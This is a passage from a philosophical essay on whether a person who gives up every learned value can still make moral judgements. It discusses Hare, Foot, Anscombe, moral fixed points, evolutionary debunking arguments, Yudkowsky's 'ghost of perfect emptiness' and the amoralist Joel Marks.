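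One reply is that the critics underestimate how much the method can change people's views, since it exposes them to arguments and facts they have never considered. Bad starting views also usually include some better ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who sees some appeal in equality and liberty, though he has little confidence in either. He could build on those hesitant judgements, but Rawls suggested discarding any judgement in which a person has little confidence, which would remove the beliefs most likely to improve him. It seems better to let him keep them and see whether he can find principles that support them.

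Another reply is that there is no better place to start. Knight says in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so there is little choice but to appeal to human judgement in some form. If a critic asks people to remove their unreasonable beliefs first, anyone who removes a belief in random killing because it is monstrous is already making a moral judgement, and must be prepared to defend it.

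T. M. Scanlon, who has defended Rawls's method at length, makes the larger concession that somebody can search for reflective equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the principles he reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the committed killer to a scientist who is so attached to creationism that his findings are unreasonable even though he seems to follow scientific procedure. The comparison is fair, but accepting it means accepting most of the objection, because a method that can't correct the killer doesn't guarantee that people with less terrible values will improve either.

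The rejection of slavery is a good test of how far internal criticism can go. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest to their fellow Quakers, some of whom owned slaves. They asked whether any of their readers would want to be enslaved, and recalled how people crossing the ocean feared that a strange ship might be Turkish and carry them off into slavery. They also argued that a colony that allowed liberty of conscience ought to allow liberty of the body. The Quakers' yearly meeting declined to judge the matter, and the Quakers of the region did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776.

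The Germantown settlers appealed to beliefs their readers already held, and their successors eventually persuaded a community to condemn something it had treated as an ordinary part of life. That community did far more than refine its existing values. Lewis allowed this kind of criticism, in which a reformer shows that a practice conflicts with a more fundamental precept. But the Quakers kept the rule that people should treat others as they would like to be treated, so they didn't replace all their values as Ruth did.

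Slaveholders also appealed to shared values. They quoted the biblical instruction that slaves should obey their masters, and they defended their property rights. Internal criticism did not ensure that the Quakers would settle this conflict correctly, and many other Christians settled it the other way for generations. Enslaved people did not need to be persuaded, and in Haiti they freed themselves by revolt. Slavery in the United States ended after a civil war, so abolition came only partly from people revising their own values.

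The objection therefore shows that gradual revision need not lead to good values in the end, but it doesn't support starting again from nothing. A slaveholder who responded to the Germantown protest by dropping all his values would have dropped the rule about treating others as he would like to be treated, which was the best reason the settlers had given him for freeing anyone.

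## 1952 to 2014: Whether "ought" keeps its meaning without familiar values

Ruth's uncle thought she ought to obey her elders, and at sixty Ruth thinks people ought to tolerate other faiths. Their values are very different, but presumably they mean the same thing by "ought", or they could not have disagreed about whether she ought to obey him. If her values had kept changing until they had nothing in common with anyone else's, it is less clear that she could still have used the word to make moral judgements. The meaning version of the argument is that "ought" loses its meaning for someone who gives up everything she was taught to value. In the 1950s several philosophers at Oxford disagreed about how much the meaning of "ought" depends on what a person values.

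### "Ought" as a command to everyone

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare argued that moral judgements prescribe actions, as commands do. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism* explains that for R. M. Hare, anyone who sincerely makes an evaluative judgement commits himself to an imperative. So if Ann sincerely judges that she ought to refuse her friend's request, she is telling herself to refuse it.

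Hare thought that a moral judgement, unlike an ordinary imperative such as "Shut the door", also has to apply to everybody in the same situation. Ann must accept that anyone else in her position ought to refuse, and that her friend ought to refuse her if she is ever the one who missed work. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare gave the example of a man who wants to send his debtor to prison but owes money to someone else. If he says that he ought to imprison his debtor, he has to say that his own creditor ought to imprison him, which few people are willing to say.

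These conditions restrict the form of a moral judgement but not its content. Philippa Foot's *Moral Arguments* (1958) describes the consequence for a man who condemns an action because it is stealing. He relies on the principle that stealing is wrong. He may be able to support this with a more general principle, but eventually he reaches one that he simply asserts and somebody else can deny. Hare called accepting such a principle a "decision of principle".

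Hare's most difficult case was the fanatic, a Nazi who believes that Jews ought to be killed. Hare imagined tricking him with apparently conclusive evidence that his real parents were Jewish. He expected most Nazis to then abandon their principle, but a true fanatic would reply that he and his family ought to die. Hare thought such people were rare but conceded that argument could not defeat a sincere one.

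On Hare's view, then, the fanatic makes a moral judgement. This view has the advantage that his victims can contradict him. They can say he is wrong about what people ought to do only if he means the same thing by "ought" as they do.

Hare's view also gives Ann a way to start again. Her parents taught her "ought" by teaching her to be honest and kind, but if Hare is right, she learned how to prescribe actions for everyone, and she can do that whatever the actions are. Suppose she tosses her coin and decides that everybody ought to promote the glory of their nation. If she is ready to live by this principle, she means as much by "ought" as she ever did. But she still has no reason to choose it over another, so Hare's theory does not help her against the choice version.

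### Rudeness and hedgehogs

Foot did not believe that people could decide for themselves what counts in favour of a moral judgement. According to *Is Moral a Dirty Word*, she answered Hare with the example of avoiding the lines in the pavement. A person could make this a rule for everybody and always follow it, but it would be strange to call it one of his moral principles.

In *Moral Arguments*, Foot discussed the word "rude", which expresses disapproval but applies only to behaviour that causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Convention makes it disrespectful for a man to keep his hat on in someone else's house, but pushing someone out of the way is disrespectful without any convention. Suppose somebody claims that it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door, though he doesn't think this offends anyone. Foot thought he would be saying the word "rude" without thinking that anything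 was rude. He could not apologise for walking slowly himself, because he would have to admit that he had offended nobody.

If this is right, a person who accepts that some behaviour causes this kind of offence cannot deny that it is rude. An evaluation then follows from a fact, which Hume's gap was supposed to rule out. A defender of the gap can say that "rude" combines a description with an attitude, and only the description follows. Foot replied that evidence is not "a sort of medicine" that people take hoping it will produce the right feeling. Someone who agrees to discuss whether an action was rude has already agreed to go by the usual evidence.

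Foot thought moral words have rules of this kind too, and that the rules concern such things as harm, benefit and importance. Hare had described a man who thinks torture is permissible. Foot asked how this man would answer the objection that torture harms people. He could say that pain does them good in the long run, but then he has to show what good it does, and he can't just decide what counts as a benefit. He could say that he counts only harm to himself. That would make him like a committee member who recommends a policy as the best thing to do and explains afterwards that he meant best for himself.

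Hare's supporters could answer that these rules belong only to our moral vocabulary, and that people with a different morality would invent other words. Foot pointed out that a rule could then be a moral one even if everybody who followed it admitted that it was completely pointless. People might insist that nobody should run round trees left-handed or look at hedgehogs by moonlight, and there would be nothing more to say about it. According to Moral Apologetics, Hare did not agree that a claim like the one about trees was unintelligible.

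Foot took the argument further in "Moral Beliefs", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) dates to 1959. She argued that even feelings depend on what a person believes. Someone who takes pride in winning a prize for the best pumpkin can't stay proud of it once he learns that someone else's pumpkin won. She then imagined a man who thinks he has a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour, and praises others for doing so. For this to be a moral belief and not a sort of game, he would have to connect the clasping with some human good or harm.

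Foot's view restricts the reasons people can give for a rule more than the rules themselves. If a village believed that the souls of its dead travelled in hedgehogs by moonlight, and that being stared at hurt them, a rule against staring at hedgehogs by moonlight would make sense. Foot also counted Nietzsche as a moralist, even though he wrote that he wanted to increase suffering, because he connected it with strength and individuality. She would not have counted him as one if he had recommended suffering because it causes absent-mindedness or wrinkles. She accepted that philosophers might draw the boundary of morality in the wrong place, and thought that if they had excluded Nietzsche, they should look more carefully at the rules of evidence.

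Most actual Nazis would count as making moral judgements by Foot's test, because they claimed that Jews were harming Germany, which was false but was the right kind of reason. Suppose a fanatic accepted that Jews had harmed nobody and that killing them would benefit nobody, but still said that they ought to die. On Foot's view, he would not be making a moral judgement. It seems strange to tell his victims this, though the view does not excuse him or make him less dangerous.

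Ann's position is different, because she has no strange values to defend. If Foot is right about rudeness, a man who thinks etiquette is nonsense can still know that keeping his hat on was rude. In the same way, Ann can know that lying to the employer would count as wrong, because he would pay a day's wages for work nobody did. She learned what people treat as harm, and she still knows it after she stops caring.

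Foot later accepted something close to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 1972 that morality gives people reasons to act only if they care about things like the welfare of others. She thought a man who had no such concerns and ignored morality would be wicked but would not be contradicting himself. Hare would say that when Ann calls the lie wrong without being ready to avoid it, she is only reporting what other people would say, as if "wrong" were in inverted commas, and is not making a moral judgement.

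### A law without a lawgiver

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that the moral "ought" had already lost its meaning for most people, whatever they valued. She accepted the word's ordinary use. A machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil, and Aristotle could discuss human conduct in much the same way. He had words for unjust and disgraceful actions, but no general word that meant what "morally wrong" means now.

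Anscombe thought the special sense came mainly from Christianity, which took the idea of ethics as God's law from the Torah. "Ought" came to mean that somebody was bound, as if by law, and calling an action wrong became like finding a defendant guilty. Later many people stopped believing in the lawgiver but kept the word and the solemn feeling that went with it. She compared this to people who still call each other "criminal" after abolishing criminal law and forgetting it existed. A philosopher who met them might conclude that the word got its meaning from a special feeling. She thought Hume had made this mistake about obligation.

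A divine command seemed to tell Ann what she ought to do only if she also accepted that she ought to obey it. Anscombe rejected this. A defendant does not need a second verdict on whether to accept the first, and a believer has an obligation simply because the law requires something of him, as the rules of a game require things of its players. This is a plausible account of what "obligation" means to a believer, but it doesn't give Ann a reason to care about the law, just as a chess player who has lost interest in the game can know that the rules forbid moving a rook diagonally without having a reason to care.

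Nietzsche had argued that unbelievers lose their right to Christian morality. Anscombe made the more damaging claim that they no longer express any thought when they use its central word, "ought". Her claim is still narrower than the meaning version, because she thought that people who lost the moral "ought" would keep some of their words for good and bad conduct.

Anscombe gave the example of a grocer who delivers potatoes to her house and sends her a bill. In normal circumstances, this is enough to make it true that she owes him money. If she refuses to pay, she is cheating him, which is a kind of injustice. She treated all of this as fact, and remarked that it would not affect what she did unless she wanted to commit or avoid injustice. She also argued that if a court punishes a man for something it knows he didn't do, anyone who denies that this is unjust is only pretending not to know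 what the word means. She therefore recommended that people stop calling actions "morally wrong" and call them "untruthful" or "unjust" instead.

Ann could follow this advice. The morning after her resolution, she can still see that telling the employer her friend was ill would be untruthful. She can't call this morally wrong in the special sense, but if she didn't believe in divine law, she couldn't have done so the day before either. If Anscombe is right, that sense depended on a belief about who makes the law, so Ann's resolution to drop her values made no difference to it.

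"Ought" probably doesn't need its original religious background either. Physicists kept using the word "atom" after they had split one, although it originally meant something that cannot be divided. Hare had offered an account of "ought" that doesn't mention God, and Anscombe thought such replacements "very fishy". She complained that Hare's theory would allow somebody to make a new decision of principle in favour of having an innocent man condemned. This is a serious moral objection to the theory, but it gives no reason to think that a person who made such a decision would mean nothing by "ought".

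### Moral fixed points

In the 2010s two American philosophers, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, developed Foot's idea into a theory of what any morality has to contain. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, proposed that certain basic moral claims mark the boundary between morality and other systems of rules. Their examples include:

- It is wrong to kill people for recreation.
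- It is wrong to humiliate others merely because one enjoys it.
- It is wrong to break a promise for convenience when somebody is relying on it.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress if helping is very easy and costs very little.

Other considerations may outweigh any of these fixed points. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also restrict them to creatures like human beings in a world like this one. Killing someone for fun might not be wrong in a world where people came back to life shortly after being killed. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that a person who rejects one or two fixed points is, to that extent, bad at moral thinking, and that a person who rejects a large number is not thinking about morality at all, but they don't say how large that number is.

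Their argument depends on a theory of concepts, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Concepts are not words or ideas in anybody's head. They are ways of thinking about things, and they exist whether or not anyone uses them.
2. Each concept has a nature that determines what it applies to. People could have used the word "wrong" for something else, but the concept of being wrong could not have been about anything else.
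3. A claim is a conceptual truth if the nature of the concepts in it makes it true. One example is that two sets with the same members are the same set.
4. The fixed points have the marks of conceptual truths. If they are true, they could not have been false. If people can know them, they can do so just by understanding them. Denying them bewilders people who have the concepts. And they set the limits of a subject, as the claim that God is perfect arguably does for talk about God.
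5. So there is good reason to think that the fixed points are conceptual truths, and that anyone who denies them has failed to grasp or acknowledge something about the concept of wrongness.

The fourth step is about evidence, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau don't claim it amounts to proof. They also deny that conceptual truths have to be obvious. For example, until 1963 it was far from obvious to philosophers that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

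It is hard to see how the concept of wrongness could include the information that human beings have bodies and feel pain. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer with a chain of conceptual links: wrongness applies only to the behaviour of rational agents, rational agents act on intentions, ordinary human beings do too, and they are mortal and can suffer. They admit that the chain does not establish any of the fixed points. It explains why the concept of wrongness is relevant to human conduct, but a person could accept every link and still ask why recreational killing counts as wrong.

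Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, object that the argument proves less than its proponents claim. They imagine a Christian who thinks that God rewards benevolence, and that a faith without this belief would not be Christianity. Even if he is right about Christianity, there may be no God, so he can conclude only that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Similarly, the concept of wrongness may guarantee that if anything is wrong, killing people for fun is wrong, but an error theorist, who thinks that nothing is wrong, can agree with that.

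Evers and Streumer argue that a killing is wrong only if there is such a thing as wrongness, which the killing alone does not guarantee. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that nobody has to say "if anyone is a bachelor, unmarried men are bachelors". But being a bachelor requires nothing beyond being an unmarried man.

Evers and Streumer's objection is convincing, but it affects the truth of the fixed points more than their role as a boundary of morality. They allow that a system of rules without the fixed points may not be a moral system. Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, defends a definition that combines such a boundary with something like Hare's requirement. On his definition, an action is morally good if it is overall important to do because of a universal principle that belongs to a system containing almost all of certain fixed points. He thinks people can reach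 such a system by reflective equilibrium, starting from the beliefs they already have.

### Judging wrongly or not judging morally

Evers and Streumer also describe an "anti-moralist" who has his own concept in place of wrongness. He avoids actions that fall under it and blames people who don't, as other people do with wrong actions. But he applies it to stopping somebody from killing for fun. His values are very alien, and philosophers who disagree about what "ought" means have to describe him differently from one another.

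If Hare is right, the anti-moralist is making moral judgements, provided that he would also forbid people to rescue him. Other people can disagree with him by calling his judgements terrible. But Hare has no standard beyond people's own principles for showing that the anti-moralist is mistaken, so the two sides can only condemn each other.

If Foot is right, whether someone with a rule against rescuing people is making a moral judgement depends on whether he can connect his rule with some good or harm. If he says that rescues make people weak, she could treat him as she treats Nietzsche. If he says nothing of the kind, his judgement isn't a moral one. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau consider two ways to describe an immoralist who praises recreational killing. Either he uses moral words to express some other concept, so he and his critics are not having a moral disagreement, or he does mean "morally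 good" and is mistaken about the concept.

Placing the anti-moralist outside morality doesn't give him a reason to change. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau accept that he and his critics may still disagree about what people have most reason to do. They leave aside why anyone should follow morality rather than a rival system, which they call "schmorality". The anti-moralist could make the same complaint about everyone else, since by his rules they fail to make the judgements that matter. Moral realists think that wrongness is real and his substitute isn't. That would settle the dispute, but it is a claim about what exists, which nobody can establish by showing what the word "wrong" means.

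Gradual replacement can also take someone across the boundary. Ruth's forty years of changes did not take her across it, because neither the values she grew up with nor those she held at sixty required her to approve of killing or humiliating people for fun. So on every account, a person can replace all her learned values and still make moral judgements. But if Ruth had kept changing, she could have rejected the fixed points one by one. Because the boundary is vague, she might then have left morality without being able to say when.

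Ann has no values, rather than alien ones, so limits on what can count as morality don't show that she has lost the meaning of "ought". An error theorist has to understand the word "wrong" to deny that it applies to anything. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think he fails to acknowledge something about the concept, but they don't think he has to be confused about it. Ann could understand "ought" as the error theorist understands "wrong", so the word need not become empty for her in the way Yudkowsky feared.

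A definition like Swinburne's requires more for a moral judgement than understanding the word "ought", at least if judging an action good means taking it to be important. Ann no longer takes anything to be important. Under Hare's theory, she could start again with any principle she was ready to live by, and under Foot's, she could recognise that an action was wrong without caring about it. To show that Ann can't make moral judgements, a defender of the argument has to combine Foot's limits on the content of moral judgements with Hare's requirement that the person making them be committed to acting on them. Even then, Ann could fully understand her friend if he told her that she ought to help him.

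## 2006 to 2014: Doubting every value because evolution produced it

Ann gave up her values because they came from her upbringing. Even if nobody taught her to feel the pang she felt for her friend, she could object to it on similar grounds. Natural selection probably gave humans the tendency to feel it, and selection favours tendencies that help animals leave descendants, whether or not they lead to true judgements. A person who rejected her learned values because of where they came from, and then her unlearned dispositions for the same reason, would have no values or dispositions left.

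### The Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street published the best-known argument about evolution and value two years before the article on constructivism that told travellers when they have a reason to board a plane. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, aimed it at realists about every kind of value, moral or not. It runs like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
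2. A realist must say either that this influence is unrelated to the truth about value, or that the two are related.
3. If they are unrelated, most of our value judgements are probably false, because selection pushed them in directions that had nothing to do with the truth.
4. If they are related, it must be because selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth about value.
5. That is a poor scientific explanation, because a simpler one accounts for more.
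6. So realists can't give a satisfactory account of how evolution influenced our values, and we should reject realism.

Street's main evidence for the first step is that people nearly everywhere share certain judgements. They think, for example, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. They could have thought that a favour was a reason to harm the person who did it, but ancestors who lived by such views would have left few descendants. She admits that this part of the argument is speculative.

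Street thinks people inherit "basic evaluative tendencies" rather than judgements. An animal with such a tendency experiences one thing as calling for another, without putting it into words. A bird may feel a pull to feed its young, and a chimpanzee may feel drawn to help another that has groomed it. These tendencies are far older than language, and they influence people's judgements without dictating them. Street suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's babies, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

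To explain the third step, Street compares the realist to someone who sets out for Bermuda, lets the wind and tides steer the boat, and could arrive only by luck. The obvious reply is that people can steer, since they have reflected on their values for thousands of years and changed many of them. Street answers that reflection always means assessing some value judgements by means of others. If selection has contaminated all of them, it has also contaminated the ones people use to assess the rest.

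Lewis also thought people have to rely on values they already hold. Street adds that if realism is true, relying on them won't help. She is right if nearly all those judgements are false. If selection had distorted only some of them, people could use the rest to correct the distorted ones, as Clara did when she changed her mind about promises to children.

Realists usually say that selection and moral truth are related, and they can point out that knowing the truth is generally useful to an animal. But knowing about a predator is useful because the predator might eat you, and a moral truth can't harm an animal in this way. According to Street, ancestors who thought they should care for their children did so, and therefore had more surviving children, whether or not the thought was true. Her explanation also covers tendencies that many people now regard as mistaken, such as treating outsiders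 worse than members of one's own group. A realist can hardly say that selection favoured this tendency because outsiders really do matter less.

Human beings can do astrophysics, even though understanding it never helped their ancestors have more children. Perhaps they can also recognise moral truths as a by-product of some other ability. Street thinks this unlikely, because a specialised ability to detect moral truths is as unlikely to have arisen by accident as the eye. Astrophysics grew out of simpler abilities to keep track of physical objects, and she asks realists to identify the simpler ability that moral knowledge grew out of. That is a fair demand, although a realist could answer that moral knowledge grew out of reasoning in general. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the more direct view that moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three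 main objections to it fail.

Pain seems to be the realist's best example, since it is surely bad for the person who has it, whatever they think about value. Street mentions patients who say, after certain drugs or operations, that they still feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. If this sensation is still pain, it is hard to see why they have any reason to get rid of it. If it isn't, then part of what makes a sensation pain is that the person minds it, so the badness of pain depends on an attitude.

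Street does not want anyone to give up valuing things. If what is good depends on people's attitudes, it is unsurprising that selection led them to value things that are good. Ann can then learn that her pang has an evolutionary history and still trust it. That history gives her reason to doubt the pang only if she believes that moral truth is independent of all attitudes and that her feelings ought to match it.

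### A mind with no starting point

In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, describes his state of mind in 1999, when he was convinced that he knew nothing about morality. He did not trust evolution, which had built him. For all he knew, morality required the extermination of the human race, and if it did, he saw no virtue in opposing it. He expected that a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out what morality required without starting from any moral assumptions. He later called this machine a "ghost of perfect emptiness".

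Yudkowsky came to think that the plan could not work. A machine has to follow some procedure, and its designer has to choose one. A designer who knows nothing about morality has no more reason to expect the answer from a long calculation than from a Ouija board, and wouldn't know how to interpret the result. Greater intelligence would not help. Yudkowsky asks how "I don't know what is right" differs from "I don't know what is wakalixes" if the speaker has no idea what would count as an answer to either. By contrast, a scientist who is willing to give up any theory still has some idea of what would count as evidence against it.

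The young Yudkowsky distrusted his moral intuitions and wanted to start again because evolution seemed a poor source of morality, but he relied on those same intuitions to make that judgement. If he discarded them all, he would lose his objection to keeping them.

Yudkowsky gives another example in *The Meaning of Right*. Someone who knows nothing about morality cannot rule out that all of it is "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". If he rejects this rule because nobody has justified it, he already believes that moral rules need justifying, and he must have got that belief about morality from somewhere.

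Yudkowsky supports his claim about meaning with an example he attributes to Davidson, an American philosopher. Somebody who thinks that beavers live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers at all, so he has no false ones. Yudkowsky concludes that a person must be right about some of morality before he can be wrong about the rest.

This example is less convincing than the argument about procedures. Suppose a girl hears her father talk about beavers and picks up all three mistakes. When she asks him whether beavers bite, she is asking about the animals he was talking about, and he can correct her. Ann can use "ought" to mean what other people mean by it, much as the girl does with "beavers". But the girl relies on somebody who knows more than she does. The young Yudkowsky distrusted the moral intuitions of the whole species, so he had no such person to ask.

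The younger Yudkowsky could have said that he would know morality when he saw it. The older Yudkowsky thinks this makes sense only for someone who trusts whatever in his brain would recognise it. He recommends accepting that trust as a starting point, open to question later like everything else. He then asks why people shouldn't also start from the belief that joy is better than sorrow.

Several readers objected in the comments. Yudkowsky had asked why a code that no human being could ever find appealing would count as a morality, rather than as a stone tablet reading "Thou shalt murder". Kip Werking replied that this confuses whether people can know what morality requires with whether its requirements are arbitrary. He gave the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died as an example of something that is unknowable now but not arbitrary, and the side of the road to drive on as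 something that everybody knows but that is fairly arbitrary. Werking thought that moral intuitions are like the rule of the road, known but arbitrary. People discover them in their DNA without having chosen them, as they might discover the command on the tablet.

Another commenter answered that his DNA has a claim on him that no tablet has, because he can't renounce his own operating system. Someone replied that being in our DNA is neither necessary nor sufficient for being moral. This seems right, since jealousy may be inborn too, and a man's inability to stop feeling jealous doesn't show that he ought to read his wife's letters. Yudkowsky has a good argument that people have to start from something in themselves, but it doesn't show that what they start from is good.

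One reader suggested that a "morally empty philosopher" could still make progress. She could work out what people should do if they want money, without wanting any herself. She could also improve her reasoning to be ready in case she ever found something worth wanting, and might study joy as a possible clue. The first suggestion is plausible, since Ann can likewise work out what would keep her friend in his job. But the philosopher has a reason to get ready only if she thinks it matters whether she does the right thing once she finds out what it is. Since that would be a value, she would not be morally empty.

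### Whether every value could be a mistake

Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about someone looking for moral answers, and Vavova gives a parallel argument about someone looking for mistakes in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014). A debunker, in her sense, argues that people should give up a belief because of how they came to hold it. Vavova thinks debunkers who appeal to evolution confuse two complaints.

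The first complaint is that we have no good reason to think our values are correct. A good reason would have to be independent of those values, since otherwise anyone could defend their values by citing them. Vavova agrees that if we set all our values aside, we will find nothing to support them, but the same is true of our senses. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside all our senses at once, we have nothing to check them with. If that were enough to make us stop trusting them, we would also have to give up our belief in evolution, which rests on what biologists have seen.

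The second complaint is that evolution gives us a positive reason to think our values are mistaken. Vavova thinks this is the better form of the argument, but that nobody can make it work against all moral beliefs at once. To show that selection has led people away from the moral truth, a debunker has to know something about what that truth is. For instance, selection may have made people suspicious of anyone who looks different from them. That is evidence of a moral mistake only for someone who believes that racial discrimination is wrong, and the debunker has told everyone to set such beliefs aside. Someone with no moral beliefs has to allow that morality "could be about anything", including exactly what selection favoured.

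If the debunker lets people keep a few assumptions, such as that pain is bad and survival is good, then selection seems to have led them towards the truth, since it made them avoid pain and try to survive. A more ambitious debunker who also attacked beliefs about what counts as a good reason for believing something could not then say that the evidence about evolution was a good reason for changing one's mind.

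Vavova concludes that the more a debunking argument calls into question, the weaker it is likely to be. An argument that challenges only a few beliefs can succeed. In one set of studies, people who read otherwise identical CVs preferred applicants with stereotypically white names. An employer who learns this has good reason to distrust his shortlist, because he already thinks names are irrelevant to the job. If he first set aside all his beliefs about what makes a good applicant, including that one, the studies could not show him that he had chosen badly.

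Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, defends the debunker with two examples. In the first, a child named Madeleine hears the phrase "morphic resonance field" on television and asks her father whether she would be any good at detecting one. He says no. She now has good reason to distrust her judgement about these fields, though she has no idea what they are. In the second, aliens implanted our moral instincts to make us obedient slaves. If we found this out, we should stop trusting those instincts. This would only require us to treat the claim that obedience is the highest good as one possibility among many, not to assume that it is false.

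Koon thinks that evolution resembles the aliens because it shaped our moral instincts to make our ancestors cooperate, and resembles a roulette wheel because it did so partly by chance. On one theory, chimpanzees became violent because they had to compete with gorillas for food on the north bank of the Congo, while bonobos grew more peaceful on the south bank, where there were no gorillas. A similarly small difference in our ancestors' surroundings might have given us a different morality.

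Koon is right that people can discover they are unreliable on a subject they know nothing about. A man who guesses the six-digit combination of a safe has no idea what the right number is, but he knows he is probably wrong because there are a million possible numbers and only one opens the safe. Vavova could ask how the debunker knows anything comparable about morality. Koon lets the debunker keep basic concepts such as permission and obligation, which may be enough to see that there are many possible moral codes. If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, however, the concept of wrongness already excludes many of them.

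The debunker also needs some standards for responding to evidence. Madeleine can learn from her father only because she thinks it reasonable to believe him. Koon uses the example of Eric to test what happens when those standards are in doubt too. Eric forms several new moral opinions, then learns that he had taken a drug that distorts all reasoning about what people ought to do or believe. He can't trust the principle that he should drop opinions he formed under the drug, but that would be a strange reason to keep them. Koon thinks Eric should suspend judgement about all such questions, even though Eric can't be confident that he should.

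Even if Koon is right about Eric, this doesn't show that Ann can make moral judgements without values, because Eric has stopped making them. An argument that undermines every moral belief doesn't supply any new ones. Debunkers like Street don't want people to end up like Eric. They think a consistent realist would, so they want people to reject realism and go on using the values they have. Vavova answers that debunkers still have to show that realism leads to Eric's position, and that they can't do this without the moral beliefs they have told realists to set aside.

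### The objection from childhood

Newborn babies have no learned values, yet most grow up to make moral judgements. So lacking learned values does not by itself stop an agent from acquiring them. One of Yudkowsky's commenters asked a related question, whether a machine could learn morality as human beings do or whether something had to be there from the start.

A defender of the argument can correctly reply that babies make no moral judgements either, so a child who takes years to begin judging is not a counterexample. But the objection still rules out the bleaker view that nobody could ever teach Ann anything about right and wrong again. If a baby can acquire values without having any to start with, Ann may be able to as well.

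A child doesn't acquire her first values by choosing them for a reason. Suppose a father tells his daughter not to hit her brother because it hurts him. The lesson works only if something in the situation already matters to her, such as her brother's crying or her father's frown. If she had never experienced anything as counting for or against anything else, her brother's pain would matter no more to her than the colour of his jumper. Praising her for being gentle wouldn't help, because she would not care about praise.

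The same problem arises for the whole species. If people could get values only from teachers who already had some, nobody could have acquired the first value.

Street's basic evaluative tendencies would explain how both the child and the species began to form values. Koon reports wide agreement that people are born with a range of moral emotions and dispositions, although there is still a dispute about how much of moral thinking is innate. Street's evidence concerns adults and other animals, so it doesn't show exactly which dispositions a baby has before she learns any values, but she must have some. The objection from childhood therefore depends on unlearned dispositions, and it counts against the argument's third premise, that an agent who drops every learned value has no values at all. If a child can begin to form values from her unlearned dispositions, Ann may be able to do the same from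 hers.

According to Street, a full value judgement takes language and the ability to step back and question what one feels, as well as a disposition. A chimpanzee that feels drawn to help a companion can't question that feeling, and neither can a baby. But Ann can describe the pang, ask herself whether her friend's distress is a reason to help him, and answer that it is. She would then have judged that his distress counts in favour of helping him, without using any value she had learned.

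Ann would still have Lewis's problem when the pang conflicted with her wish to stay out of trouble. Parents help children with such conflicts by telling a girl, for example, that her brother's pain matters more than her wish for his toy. She believes them before she is old enough to ask why. Ann is already old enough to ask, and although she could gradually come to share other people's priorities by living among them, as a child does, she would not have chosen those priorities for a reason.

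So people probably don't need learned values to see that something counts in favour of an action. They may well need them to decide what they ought to do when considerations conflict, unless Aquinas or Kant is right that reason can decide this without being taught. The claim that nobody can judge without any values is easier to defend if it also covers unlearned dispositions, because an agent with neither learned values nor unlearned dispositions would have no basis for judging or for learning to judge.

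Someone who distrusts everything that evolution produced hasn't necessarily given it up, because refusing to treat a feeling as a reason doesn't remove the feeling. As Street notes, people can disavow one of their tendencies and fight against it, which they wouldn't have to do if it had gone. Ann could decide that her pang is only a product of natural selection and still feel it for years. One day she might help her friend because of it, and think she was right to.

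## Since the 1970s: People who gave up moral belief, lost moral feeling or changed their values

Ann might still feel her pang after deciding to distrust it, and something similar happened to Joel Marks, an American philosopher who had defended Kant's ethics for most of his career. He recalls in *Desirism* (2022) that on Christmas Day 2007 he suddenly became convinced that morality was a myth. Fifteen years later, he was still trying to bring his feelings into line with that conviction.

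Marks lost a belief, but other people have lost moral feelings through a brain injury, or seem never to have had them. Psychologists have also measured how ordinary people's values change. Nobody in these groups is known to have dropped every learned value at once, so these cases can't test the argument about Ann directly. But each person lost or changed part of what she gave up, and we can ask what they had left.

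### Philosophers who gave up morality

Marks had become an error theorist, meaning he thought that no moral judgement is true. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie made this view well known in 1977, in a book that opens with the claim that there are no objective values.

In *Ethics Without Errors*, Dines (2023) explains a later argument for moral error theory, by Richard Joyce, which has two steps. The first is to identify a property that a thing must have for a word to apply to it. Some Polynesian cultures, for example, call a thing "tapu" only if it carries a kind of pollution that spreads by contact and that people can remove by ritual washing. The second is to point out that nothing has this property, so nothing is tapu. Joyce thinks an obligation is supposed to give people a reason to act whatever they want. He argues that there are no such reasons, and therefore no obligations.

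People sometimes keep a word after learning that they were wrong about the thing it names. They once thought water was an element, but they kept the word because they could still use it for the stuff that puts out fires. Joyce's argument works only if morality is more like tapu than water. A constructivist such as Street could say that morality is like water, and that people can keep talking about what they ought to do after they learn that their reasons depend on what they value.

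In *An Amoral Manifesto (Part I)* (2010), Marks told the readers of his magazine column, "Moral Moments", that he had given up morality altogether, including the word. He thought religious commands would make some sense if there were a God to issue them, but he was an atheist and could no longer see how there could be moral commands without a commander. He proposed to live by desire instead, and called this "desirism". He remained a vegetarian because he didn't want animals to suffer or die for purposes he considered trivial. He would not tell another amoralist who ate meat that she was wrong, but he would describe factory farming to her and hope that it upset her too. If it didn't, he could still try to persuade enough other people to change what shops sold and what governments allowed.

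Marks recommended that people examine their desires logically, and with as much relevant information as they could reasonably get, before acting on them. Someone who kicks dogs for fun might stop wanting to once he learned how much they feel. But Marks accepted that a sadist could know all the facts about a dog's pain and want to keep kicking it even more.

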